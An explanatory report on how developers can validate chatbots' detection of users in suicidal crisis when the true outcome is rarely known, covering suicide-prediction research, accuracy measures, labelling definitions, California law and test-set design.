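# Validating AI detection of user crisis without clinical ground truth

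## What crisis detection does and why the right answer is rarely known

Crisis detection is the attempt to recognise, from what a person types to a chatbot, that they may be suicidal or in other acute distress. Developers build it into general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude because people in distress turn to them, whether or not they were designed for that. The detector can be the chatbot itself, a separate program that monitors the conversation, or both.

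Validating a detector means finding out how often it is right. For many medical tests, the process is laborious but simple. Researchers apply the test, use a better method to establish who has the disease, and compare the results. Statisticians call the true answer for each case the ground truth, which a chatbot developer almost never has.

Joel, an invented user, is 34 and opens a chatbot late on a Sunday. He asks for help wording a message to his manager, because he wants to drop his Thursday shifts. In his second message he asks for a version that sounds less like whining, and mentions that he has slept badly for weeks. In his third he writes that everything takes effort, even the washing-up, since he and his partner split up in the spring. The chatbot offers some advice about sleep. In his fourth message he says that his sister keeps ringing, that he doesn't answer, and that he thinks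 she would have an easier year without him to worry about. In his fifth he asks for a page of instructions for looking after his dog, "in case someone else has to take over", and the chatbot writes it.

In his sixth message, Joel says that some nights he would rather not wake up. The chatbot asks whether he is thinking about killing himself. In his seventh, he answers, "I've thought about it, more this week. I'm not going to do anything tonight." The chatbot gives him a helpline number and urges him to ring his sister. In his eighth, he thanks it and asks for the final version of the note to his manager. He then closes the app, and the company learns nothing more about him.

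### Where detection happens and what a flag sets off

In Joel's case the chatbot itself did the detecting, and its replies are the only record of this. Anthropic shapes such replies from its model Claude by rewarding appropriate answers during training and by giving the model standing instructions before each conversation on Claude.ai.

Anthropic also runs a separate detector there. A classifier, which is a small AI model, scans active conversations and triggers a banner that points the user to a helpline or a chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, supplies the contacts for more than 170 countries. Anthropic's published protocol says the banner should also appear when a user wants advice on helping somebody else in distress, or is working on fiction with significant themes of suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist writing about suicide is therefore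 correct by Anthropic's standard, although it would be a false positive for a detector of people in crisis. These broad criteria are reasonable here, since an unnecessary banner barely inconveniences the novelist.

Other consequences are more serious. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the "safety summaries" it has since added, short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. If Joel came back on Wednesday with a harmless-looking question, such a note could change how the chatbot interpreted it.

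Human reviewers check a flag when it may be passed to another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which trained reviewers read the conversation before the company alerts someone the user has chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that this does nothing for users who never set it up. The scheme still goes further than earlier practice. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the large AI companies' practices as of February 2026 and knew of none that passed self-harm cases to the police or put a user directly in touch with a human helper.

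Recognising a crisis is separate from responding to it well. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, the chatbot successfully detected the crisis, acknowledging the thoughts and listing the US crisis line, 988. But the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought that the chatbot was responding to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily her state of mind, and that it should have explored why she would not tell her therapist. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported new research that similarly found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

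Conversely, a chatbot that added a helpline number to every sad message would often respond acceptably without having recognised anything. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of its test scenarios with several turns. This score measures replies, so it can't be used as a detection rate. The same post gives no error rates for the banner classifier.

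### Four things a detector might be detecting

Was Joel in crisis? It depends on the target, the thing the detector is supposed to detect, and there are at least four candidates.

**Words that express suicidal thoughts** are the easiest, because a careful reader can settle this from the transcript. In his sixth message, Joel expresses a wish to be dead, which clinicians call passive ideation, and in his seventh he expresses thoughts of killing himself, which they call active ideation. Someone still has to decide which message counts as the first.

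**The person's present state** cannot be read directly from Joel's transcript, which is only evidence of it. He may have been in crisis from the first message, when he was writing about shifts, or he may have been calmer when he wrote the seventh than at any other time that week. Saltz and Leibowicz describe risk as a range that runs from passive thoughts through planning and intent to an attempt, and note that people can move along it in either direction, sometimes within one conversation. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the company's systems may not reflect what the user "is feeling at this moment". A clinician could have interviewed Joel that evening with a structured tool such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, but the accuracy of the result would still have depended largely on his candour.

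**Imminent danger** is the chance that Joel acts within hours or days. The evidence is mixed, because he says he will do nothing tonight but has just written instructions for somebody else to look after his dog. Nobody can look up the answer afterwards, since his being alive on Tuesday would be consistent with both low and high danger. The only reference for one person on one night is therefore somebody's judgement.

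**A later attempt or death** is an event, so whether it happened has a definite answer if someone sets a follow-up period and checks. Suppose Joel calls his sister on Monday and makes no attempt in the following year. A detector that flagged his seventh message then gets four different scores.

| Target | What would settle it | Joel | The flag at message seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reading the transcript | Yes | Correct, perhaps one message late |
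| Present state | An interview that evening | Probably, but unconfirmed | Probably correct |
| Imminent danger | Expert judgement | Experts could differ | Open to dispute |
| Attempt or death within a year | Following him up | No | False alarm |

These differences are large in whole populations as well. A national survey from SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, found that among American adults in 2025, 13.9 million had serious thoughts of suicide, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted suicide. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicide deaths at all ages for the same year. That is nearly 300 adults with serious thoughts for every death.

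*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that only 41% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. The studies varied a great deal, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even a detector that caught every suicidal statement without error could miss a large share of later deaths, and nearly all of its flags would be for people who do not die by suicide.

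### Why the answers are missing

The right answer is rarely known partly because suicide attempts and deaths are rare. If a chatbot's users resembled American adults in general, about nine in every 1,000 would attempt suicide in a given year, and most likely none would die. A company would need to follow a great many users to collect even a modest number of outcomes, and companies do not do this. For concerns that automated systems miss, Anthropic's protocol mentions user reports and third-party referrals, so someone has to know about the concern and choose to write in. In Rottenberg's case, the record was found only because her best friend asked to see her laptop months after her death. Official statistics are no substitute because final US mortality figures usually appear about 11 months after the year ends, as Ahmad and colleagues explain, and death certificates do not record chatbot accounts.

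Many people also conceal suicidal thoughts. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues combined 94 studies in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* and estimated that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told another person. The share was lower among those who died by suicide than in community samples. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* analyses a Dutch health survey of 14,322 adults, in which 719 people reported suicidal thoughts in the past year and 48% of them had not disclosed them. These figures leave out anyone who would not admit to such thoughts in a survey.

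Clinicians cannot always supply the right answer, because some patients hide suicidal thoughts from them. Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal, according to her mother. A study that used the therapist's notes as ground truth would have counted the chatbot as raising a false alarm for correctly recognizing that she was. Hallford and colleagues also found that people disclose more in writing online than in speech, so the chat log may be better evidence than the clinic's file for some users, though it will be worse for those who type nothing about being suicidal.

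Health records would help, since past attempts and past self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk. But Saltz and Leibowicz write that most AI systems have no access to that history and no safe way to ask for it that complies with US health-privacy law. Hospitals do not normally have access to the user's chat.

The last obstacle would remain even with perfect records, because a flag is supposed to change what happens next. Suppose a user sees a banner, calls the helpline, and is alive a year later. Either the flag was a false alarm or it worked, and the record would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to flag people silently and watch what they did without help, which nobody is allowed to do.

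### Hits, misses and the measures built on them

Every method for coping with missing ground truth uses the same small table. Suppose the detector's target is a user's present state, and we know that 20 of 1,000 users are in crisis tonight. The detector flags 65 users.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 hits | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 misses | 931 correct passes | 935 |
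| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 931 / (931 + 49) = 95%.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)**, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real: 16 / (16 + 49), or about 25%.
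- **Base rate** is how common the target is in the group: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.

If 2% of users are in crisis, about three in four flags from a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity will be wrong. Even 2% is a generous assumption, since OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

A developer sees only the two totals on the right of this table, 65 flagged and 935 not flagged. It can roughly estimate the PPV by reading the 65 flagged conversations, at least if the target is what users wrote. The four misses are among the other 935 people, and without an estimate of the number of misses, the developer cannot calculate the sensitivity or the base rate.

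Researchers who know the outcomes can fill in every cell. Across the studies that McHugh and colleagues gathered, with expressed suicidal thoughts as the test and later suicide as the target, there were 2,082 hits, 125,034 false alarms, 3,729 misses and 4,538,458 correct passes. Dividing the hits by the sum of hits and misses gives a sensitivity of 36%. The pooled estimate is higher, at 41%, probably because two very large studies from outside psychiatry supply over 90% of the people and pooling limits their influence.

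Sensitivity also depends on whether the table counts messages or conversations. Suppose the target is words, Joel's sixth and seventh messages both qualify, and the detector fires only on the seventh. Its sensitivity for Joel is 50% by message and 100% by conversation. Both figures are correct, so readers can learn little from a published figure unless the developer states the unit.

Because so many cells are blank, a validation has to build on partial evidence, and some steps depend on others. It starts with research that followed people to a known outcome, which shows how well anyone predicts suicide when the predictions can be checked. The developer then defines the crisis it means to detect and asks clinicians to label a test set. If there are too few clinician labels, it can try substitutes that are easy to obtain, such as whether someone posted in a suicide-support forum. It can test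 long conversations like Joel's, including at which message the flag arrives, with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play people at different levels of risk. The developer next corrects for wrong labels, calculates false alarms at a realistic base rate, and chooses a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Finally, it samples unflagged conversations from real traffic to estimate the misses and, with proper consent and safeguards, finds out what happened to some of the people whose conversations were flagged.

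## What suicide prediction research shows when outcomes are known

Hospitals, insurers and national registers have records of who later harmed themselves or died, which chatbot companies lack. Researchers have used such records for decades to test whether anyone can predict suicide. They found that accuracy is low, and several of the mistakes that made it look higher are easy to repeat when testing a chatbot.

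### Accuracy across 53 studies

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Each study trained an algorithm to find combinations of patient details, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, associated with later suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. Thirty-six were cohort studies, which check what happened to every patient in a group. The other 17 were case-control studies, which compare people known to have harmed themselves or died by suicide with a chosen set of people who had not.

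| Outcome and design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Self-harm, cohort | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Either, cohort | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Self-harm, case-control | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 0.2 |

In the cohort studies, then, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

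A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move our estimate for one person. The positive ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that the test wrongly flags. A detector that flags 80% of users in crisis and 5% of everyone else has a ratio of 80 / 5 = 16, because a flag is 16 times as common among people in crisis. (Spittal and colleagues estimated their pooled ratios by simulation, so these don't exactly match the rounded percentages.)

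Multiplying the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for a flagged patient. About 2% of patients die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, which is odds of 2 to 98. A flag with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. The same calculation with a negative ratio of 0.6 lowers the risk for patients without a flag from 2% to about 1.2%, so the absence of a flag is hardly reassuring.

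Spittal and colleagues calculated what a flag would mean in six populations. A ratio of 10 is about the best their pooled results reached, and a ratio of 50 is hypothetical.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
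| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

A public chatbot used to predict suicide is closest to the top row. Even the lower rows make prediction look easier than it usually is, because they allow a full year for the outcome to occur. Clinicians usually want to know about the next few days or weeks, and only 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital. The base rate for a forecast about tonight would be even lower.

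### Fifty years of similar results

These figures disappointed people partly because machine learning was supposed to improve on decades of poor prediction. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved. Because most of those studies tested risk factors one at a time, Franklin and colleagues recommended algorithms that could combine many.

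In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) then reviewed models of that kind. They concluded that the models classified people accurately overall, but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Both can be true because suicide is rare. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide, a program that flags nobody is right 99.99% of the time.

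*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) covers 102 models from studies of 20 million people, 106,902 of whom died by suicide. The pooled sensitivity was 44% and the specificity 84%. Among the 36 cohort studies, the pooled positive predictive value was 2.8%. This probably overstates how well the models predict suicide, because exploratory models are fitted to deaths that have already happened, and the reviewers excluded tests on new data.

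Compared with those results, the newer algorithms seem to predict the same share of deaths with about a third of the false alarms. I would not put much weight on this because the two reviews cover different patients and cut-offs.

Corke and colleagues compared prediction methods across the studies they had collected. The odds of suicide were 11.6 times as high among people whom machine learning rated high-risk as among those it rated lower, compared with 4.7 times for clinicians' judgement. The margins of error were so wide that chance could explain the difference.

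### Why published accuracy runs high

Case-control studies produce the most misleading figures. In a sample of 100 patients who attempted suicide and 100 people who did not, even a coin toss has a PPV of 50%. A study by Cansel and colleagues, included in the review by Spittal and colleagues, compared people who came to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. Of the people its algorithm flagged, 83.5% had attempted suicide. The algorithm's positive likelihood ratio was 6.2, which gives a PPV of about 12% at the 2.1% base rate of self-harm in the cohort studies.

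A case-control design can also raise sensitivity, which for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies. This is probably because healthy people differ so much from patients in a psychiatric emergency that a low threshold flags most cases and few controls. On a ward, an algorithm has to distinguish between patients who are all unwell. A chatbot test that mixed suicidal messages with requests for recipes would be easy for the same reason.

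The timing of the data can also reveal the outcome to a model. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which examined 167 models, describes one study that counted back from the first suicide attempt for patients who had made one and from the last recorded clinic visit for the rest. Staff on a ward couldn't use such a model because they don't know when an attempt will happen. A developer would repeat the mistake by ending every crisis transcript just before the user's disclosure and every ordinary transcript wherever it stopped.

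Researchers have externally validated only 14 of the 167 models (8%), meaning they tested them on people from a different dataset. The usual measure of performance is the C index, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. For self-harm, the median was 0.85 in the original studies and 0.73 in external validations. For suicide, it fell from 0.82 to 0.76, but for the two outcomes combined, it rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Because so few models were externally validated, the original and external medians come from different sets of models, and some individual models still performed well on new data.

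Some suicide prediction studies count clinic visits instead of people, so one death within 90 days of two visits can count as two correct predictions. Corke and colleagues found that prediction appeared stronger in studies that counted visits. Chatbot developers also have to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users.

Finally, the outcome records have gaps and errors. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, which covers five US health systems, defined suicide attempts by diagnosis codes. These codes only had to be correct more than 70% of the time when clinicians checked them against patient files. Such gaps and errors can raise or lower measured accuracy. They probably raise it when the warning signs and outcomes come from the same hospital's records, because patients who visit often have more of both on file. Consistent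 with this, Corke and colleagues found weaker prediction in studies that took deaths from an external mortality database than in studies that used local data.

Few studies avoid all these problems. Spittal and colleagues judged three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated the development of all 167 models at high risk of bias.

### Low base rates and unstable estimates

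Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, show that a study of thousands of people can provide little evidence. They trained a model on half of a group of Boston patients with multiple sclerosis and tested it on the other half, about 7,500 people, of whom only 52 had a recorded suicide attempt or death. At 90% specificity, the model flagged 19 of the 52 and 751 others, so about one flag in 40 was correct. The correct flags came an average of 4.6 years before the event.

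The model identified 19 of the 52 cases, a sensitivity of 37%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 50%. The specificity is calculated from more than 7,500 people, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. When the base rate is low, researchers are therefore least certain about sensitivity, the figure that matters most.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, argue that this difficulty is inherent in the field. If 1% of people have the outcome, and a risk factor found in 10% of people doubles the risk, a study needs more than 14,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Models with many factors need more people, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten outcomes per factor. They cite one hospital study that examined 272 factors with 33 suicides. With so many factors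 and so few deaths, a model can easily fit patterns that appear in the sample only by chance.

Larger samples make the estimates steadier but don't make the predictions stronger. A model needs a positive likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a 1% risk to 10%, and 99 to raise it to 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that ratios that large are realistic.

Validating suicide prediction against actual deaths is even harder for a public chatbot. Under one widely used checklist, an external validation should include at least 100 people with the outcome. If one user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a developer would have to follow a million users for a year to observe about 100 deaths.

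### Suicidal thoughts, denials and later deaths

Most chatbot detectors look for expressions of suicidal thoughts, so it matters how well those predict death. The studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled give different answers for psychiatric patients and for everyone else:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Non-psychiatric | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

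The PPVs come from cohort studies that followed people for an average of nine years across both settings. Outside psychiatry, about three in 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, and nearly 80% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when assessed.

Suicidal thoughts are so common among psychiatric patients that they do little to narrow down who is at risk of suicide. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency presentations to a general psychiatry service, and these thoughts were very weakly associated with suicide.

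Some suicidal statements may predict suicide better than others. In the review by McHugh and colleagues, the odds of later suicide were 8.5 times as high among people with suicide plans as among those without, and 3.0 times as high among people with a wish to die, though only four studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die. Timing may also matter. Most of the studies asked about suicidal thoughts once, at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years, and such thoughts can come and go within days. Users may tell a chatbot about these thoughts much closer to an attempt, which could make them more informative, but McHugh and colleagues left that question open.

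People also deny suicidal thoughts shortly before acting on them. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the previous week or month. Denial gives a clinician very little information. It isn't a warning sign in itself, because about half of all people with suicidal thoughts deny them in interviews.

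Whether people disclose suicidal thoughts can depend on how they are asked. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the telephone less than 24 hours later. If researchers had used the telephone answers to check the app reports, they would have counted more than half of the correct reports as errors.

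Medical records are also a weak check, because they often don't mention suicidal communication by people who later die by suicide. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a review of Swedish records, found that about 90% of the young people had contact with health care in the two years before their deaths, but staff had noted some form of suicidal communication for only about 30%, and plans for 13%. Records are incomplete partly because staff often don't assess suicide risk. In *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, also from Sweden, about a third of patients saw a doctor in their last month, and most of them had no suicide risk assessment.

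Formal assessments also often fail to identify people who later die by suicide. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* cites a UK national inquiry into people who died by suicide after contact with mental health services. Among those whose clinicians had completed a risk tool at their last appointment, 83% had been rated as low risk or no risk.

### Screening and the case for probabilities

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients get intensive treatment. They found that the algorithms met one of 12 accepted principles for screening programmes and partly met another. In their view, hospitals should offer everyone treated for self-harm an assessment of needs, treatment for the risks that can change, and proven aftercare, without sorting patients into high and low risk.

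Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already answered earlier criticism of this kind. They object to sorting patients by a cut-off, because it treats patients just above and just below it as different and everyone above it as the same. They would instead give clinicians a probability and judge the model partly on calibration, which is whether about 2% of the people given a 2% risk go on to have the outcome. They also argue that a low PPV may be acceptable when the help offered is inexpensive and harmless. Their example is OxSATS, an 11-item calculator that Fazel helped develop. It estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm and was built with data on more than 37,000 people in Sweden. In external validation, it had a C index of 0.77 and good calibration.

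The two sides often look at the same results. Spittal and colleagues cite a model for US mental health patients in which the top 5% of risk scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. That concentration of risk is useful to a health service with few staff. But the PPV was about 0.3%, so there would be more than 300 flags for each suicide.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues found five models with adequate calibration and ranking in external validation, so some models can estimate suicide risk. But two of the five, both of which predict suicide deaths, overestimated the risk two- to four-fold for some of the highest-scoring patients, whom a service would act on first. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. It is reasonable to use predicted probabilities to supplement a clinician's assessment,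 as Fanshawe and Fazel propose.

A chatbot developer can't yet make the same case, because it lacks the outcomes needed to check calibration.

### Recognising a crisis and forecasting an act

In suicide research, "prediction" can mean recognizing past attempts or forecasting later outcomes, and the difference matters a great deal for chatbots. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations*, a systematic review, found that 51% of its studies "predicted" suicide attempts that patients had already made. Only about 20% followed patients forward to see what happened next.

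Recognition is usually easier than prediction because the evidence already exists. When Joel writes that he has thought about killing himself, the detector only has to interpret the message. Whether he makes an attempt in the next year also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether his sister visits or he loses his job. Stated suicidal thoughts are also far more common than suicide deaths, so researchers can collect enough examples to measure sensitivity properly.

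In one of the case-control studies reviewed by Spittal and colleagues, Edgcomb and colleagues identified children whose emergency visits were related to suicide with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 92%. This is much better than the 46% sensitivity for self-harm in cohort studies, but the comparison favors their study because nearly half the children in it were cases.

Even a perfect detector of suicidal statements would predict suicide only as well as the statements themselves do. A developer that reports 99% sensitivity for such statements therefore has no grounds for claiming that its detector can predict suicide.

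Recognising a crisis matters even when suicide cannot be predicted well. McHugh and colleagues still regard asking about suicidal thoughts as a central clinical skill, because people who express them are communicating their distress. Joel's seventh message calls for a careful reply whether or not he would ever make an attempt, and a researcher does not need to wait a year for the outcome to check whether the detector recognised that.

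## Defining a crisis and building a test set labelled by clinicians

If a user writes that everything takes effort, even the washing-up, one clinician might call it a crisis and another a bad month. They can't settle the disagreement without a shared definition of a crisis. A developer therefore needs to write that definition before assembling a set of cases and asking clinicians to label them.

### Target, unit and severity

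The user's words are the most practical of the four possible targets for a test set. A developer can instead ask clinicians whether the user is probably in crisis, but should describe the label as the clinicians' opinion about someone they have never met.

The definition also has to specify whether labels apply to single messages or whole conversations. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents small classifiers for mental-health chatbots and a test set in which psychologists labelled every user message in light of the messages before it. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) merges all of a user's messages from a conversation into one text and gives that text a single label. The choice greatly affects the measured rate of unsafe content. In the MindGuard test set, 3.7% of messages are unsafe, but 25.4% of conversations contain at least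 one unsafe message.

Message labels suit a detector that has to act during the conversation, but they need a rule for whether risk shown in earlier messages carries over to later ones. Joel's eighth message only thanks the chatbot and asks for the final version of his note. Under the MindGuard rules, it would probably be labelled safe, because the label depends on whether the current message introduces a new sign of risk. If the developer wants to know whether Joel is still at risk, the message should be labelled positive.

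For severity, many clinicians use the Columbia scale, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a common language for different providers. It is a structured interview with five levels of suicidal thinking:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method in mind
3. thoughts that include a possible method, without any intention of acting
4. some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan
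5. a specific plan and the intention of carrying it out

The interviewer records acts separately, including attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations. Self-injury without any wish to die has its own entry.

Joel's sixth message matches level 1 almost word for word. His seventh is at least level 2 and may be higher, but the chatbot never asked about a method or a plan. An interviewer would have asked, but someone labelling a transcript can't, so the form needs a "not stated" box beside "yes" and "no". Otherwise labellers will record silence as a denial. The page about the dog is even harder to label. It counts as preparation if Joel wrote it because he expected to die, and as ordinary prudence if he was thinking of a week in hospital.

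Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate about whether clinicians should assign risk levels to people at all, since someone rated low-risk may act soon afterwards and someone rated high-risk may suffer from the treatment that follows. Applying the levels to messages avoids part of this problem, because a label such as "this message expresses a wish to be dead" describes the text without predicting what Joel will do.

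### Rules for messages that look like a crisis

Most arguments between labellers will be about messages that contain alarming words for some other reason. A developer can settle many of these in advance. The examples and rules below are invented:

| Kind of message | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "This rota is killing me" | No crisis, unless other messages suggest one |
| Past episode | "I tried to end my life at 19. I'm well now" | No crisis, unless the user links it to present thoughts |
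| Fiction | A novelist wants a scene in which a character would rather not wake up | No crisis, unless the details match the user's own life |
| Research | A student asks how common suicidal thoughts are | No crisis |
| Someone else | "My brother says he'd rather not wake up" | The user is not in crisis, but a helpline banner is right |

Farinhas and colleagues have similar rules for idiom and past events. They treat "I'm drowning in work" and old traumas with no sign of current risk as safe, but count a past suicide attempt as unsafe if the user connects it with present thoughts. Their examples for the categories don't include fiction or research.

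The message from Joel's sister needs two labels, one for whether this user is in crisis and one for whether the product should offer help, because the answers differ.

Published definitions also disagree about quite ordinary disclosures. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues have six crisis labels (suicidal ideation, anxiety crisis, self-harm, risk-taking, violent thoughts, and drug or alcohol problems) and a seventh for no crisis. They count passive wishes as suicidal ideation, and one of their examples is a user who wonders whether everyone would be better off without them. In their training data, Farinhas and colleagues counted passive thoughts as safe if the person also had strong protective factors, meaning circumstances that lower the risk. A reasonable labeller might classify Joel's messages like this:

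| Joel's message | Columbia scale | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Farinhas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. His sister would have an easier year without him to worry about | No level, since he states no wish to die | Suicidal ideation | Open to dispute |
| 5. Instructions for the dog | A preparation, if he expects to die | No crisis, if read alone | Open to dispute |
| 6. Some nights he would rather not wake up | Level 1 | Suicidal ideation | Depends on what protects him |
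| 7. He has thought about it, more this week, but won't do anything tonight | Level 2 or higher | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm risk, though he denies that it is imminent |

A detector that first flags a crisis at message six is two messages late under one definition of a crisis, on time under another and possibly too early under a third. The sensitivity of two detectors can be meaningfully compared only if their developers used the same definition.

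### What California asks operators to measure

In California, part of the definition is now a legal matter. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think the term probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because the legal test is whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The duty to refer therefore depends on what users say. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. A separate clause requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law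 does not define those methods.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of detection. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One refers 900 of them and nobody else. The other refers 500 of them and 400 people who are writing fiction. Both report 900 referrals. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the bill would have had operators report how often they detected suicidal ideation. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes regular third-party audits as part of the bill. A count of detections would still have combined correct detections with false alarms, but an auditor could have read a sample and separated them.

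The state has since added a second detection target for children. Under Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Before releasing a new chatbot to children, the operator must also summarise its evaluations of possible harms and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. These duties begin in July 2027. A company with teenage users will therefore need labels for both suicidal statements and imminent danger, and clinicians will find imminent danger much harder to label.

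### Choosing the cases

A test set needs clear positives, such as Joel's seventh message, and indirect ones, such as his fourth. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a theory that people come to want suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. Joel's fourth message has traces of both feelings, since he ignores his sister's calls and thinks she would be better off without the worry.

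The test set also needs negatives that resemble the positives. For the MindGuard conversations, ten licensed psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a therapy chatbot. They produced both low-risk and high-risk conversations for each of seven patient types. This is a good design because a detector can't succeed just by identifying depression.

A set made up of extreme cases flatters a detector. Suppose one catches 98% of explicit statements and 60% of indirect ones, and correctly passes 99% of everyday requests and 85% of look-alikes. Its overall scores then depend on the mix:

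| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 90 explicit and 10 indirect positives; 90 everyday requests and 10 look-alikes | 94% | 98% |
| 40 explicit and 60 indirect positives; 40 everyday requests and 60 look-alikes | 75% | 91% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Epidemiologists call this effect of case mix spectrum bias, and it is one reason the case-control studies of suicide prediction looked so good. Publishing the result for each kind of case addresses the problem, because anyone who later learns the mix in real conversations can work out the overall figures.

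Deliberately difficult cases distort the result in the other direction. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to make its models fail, so that there is room to measure improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 as complying with the company's policy 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent ordinary use. They can be used to compare two versions of a model, but not to estimate how many users it fails.

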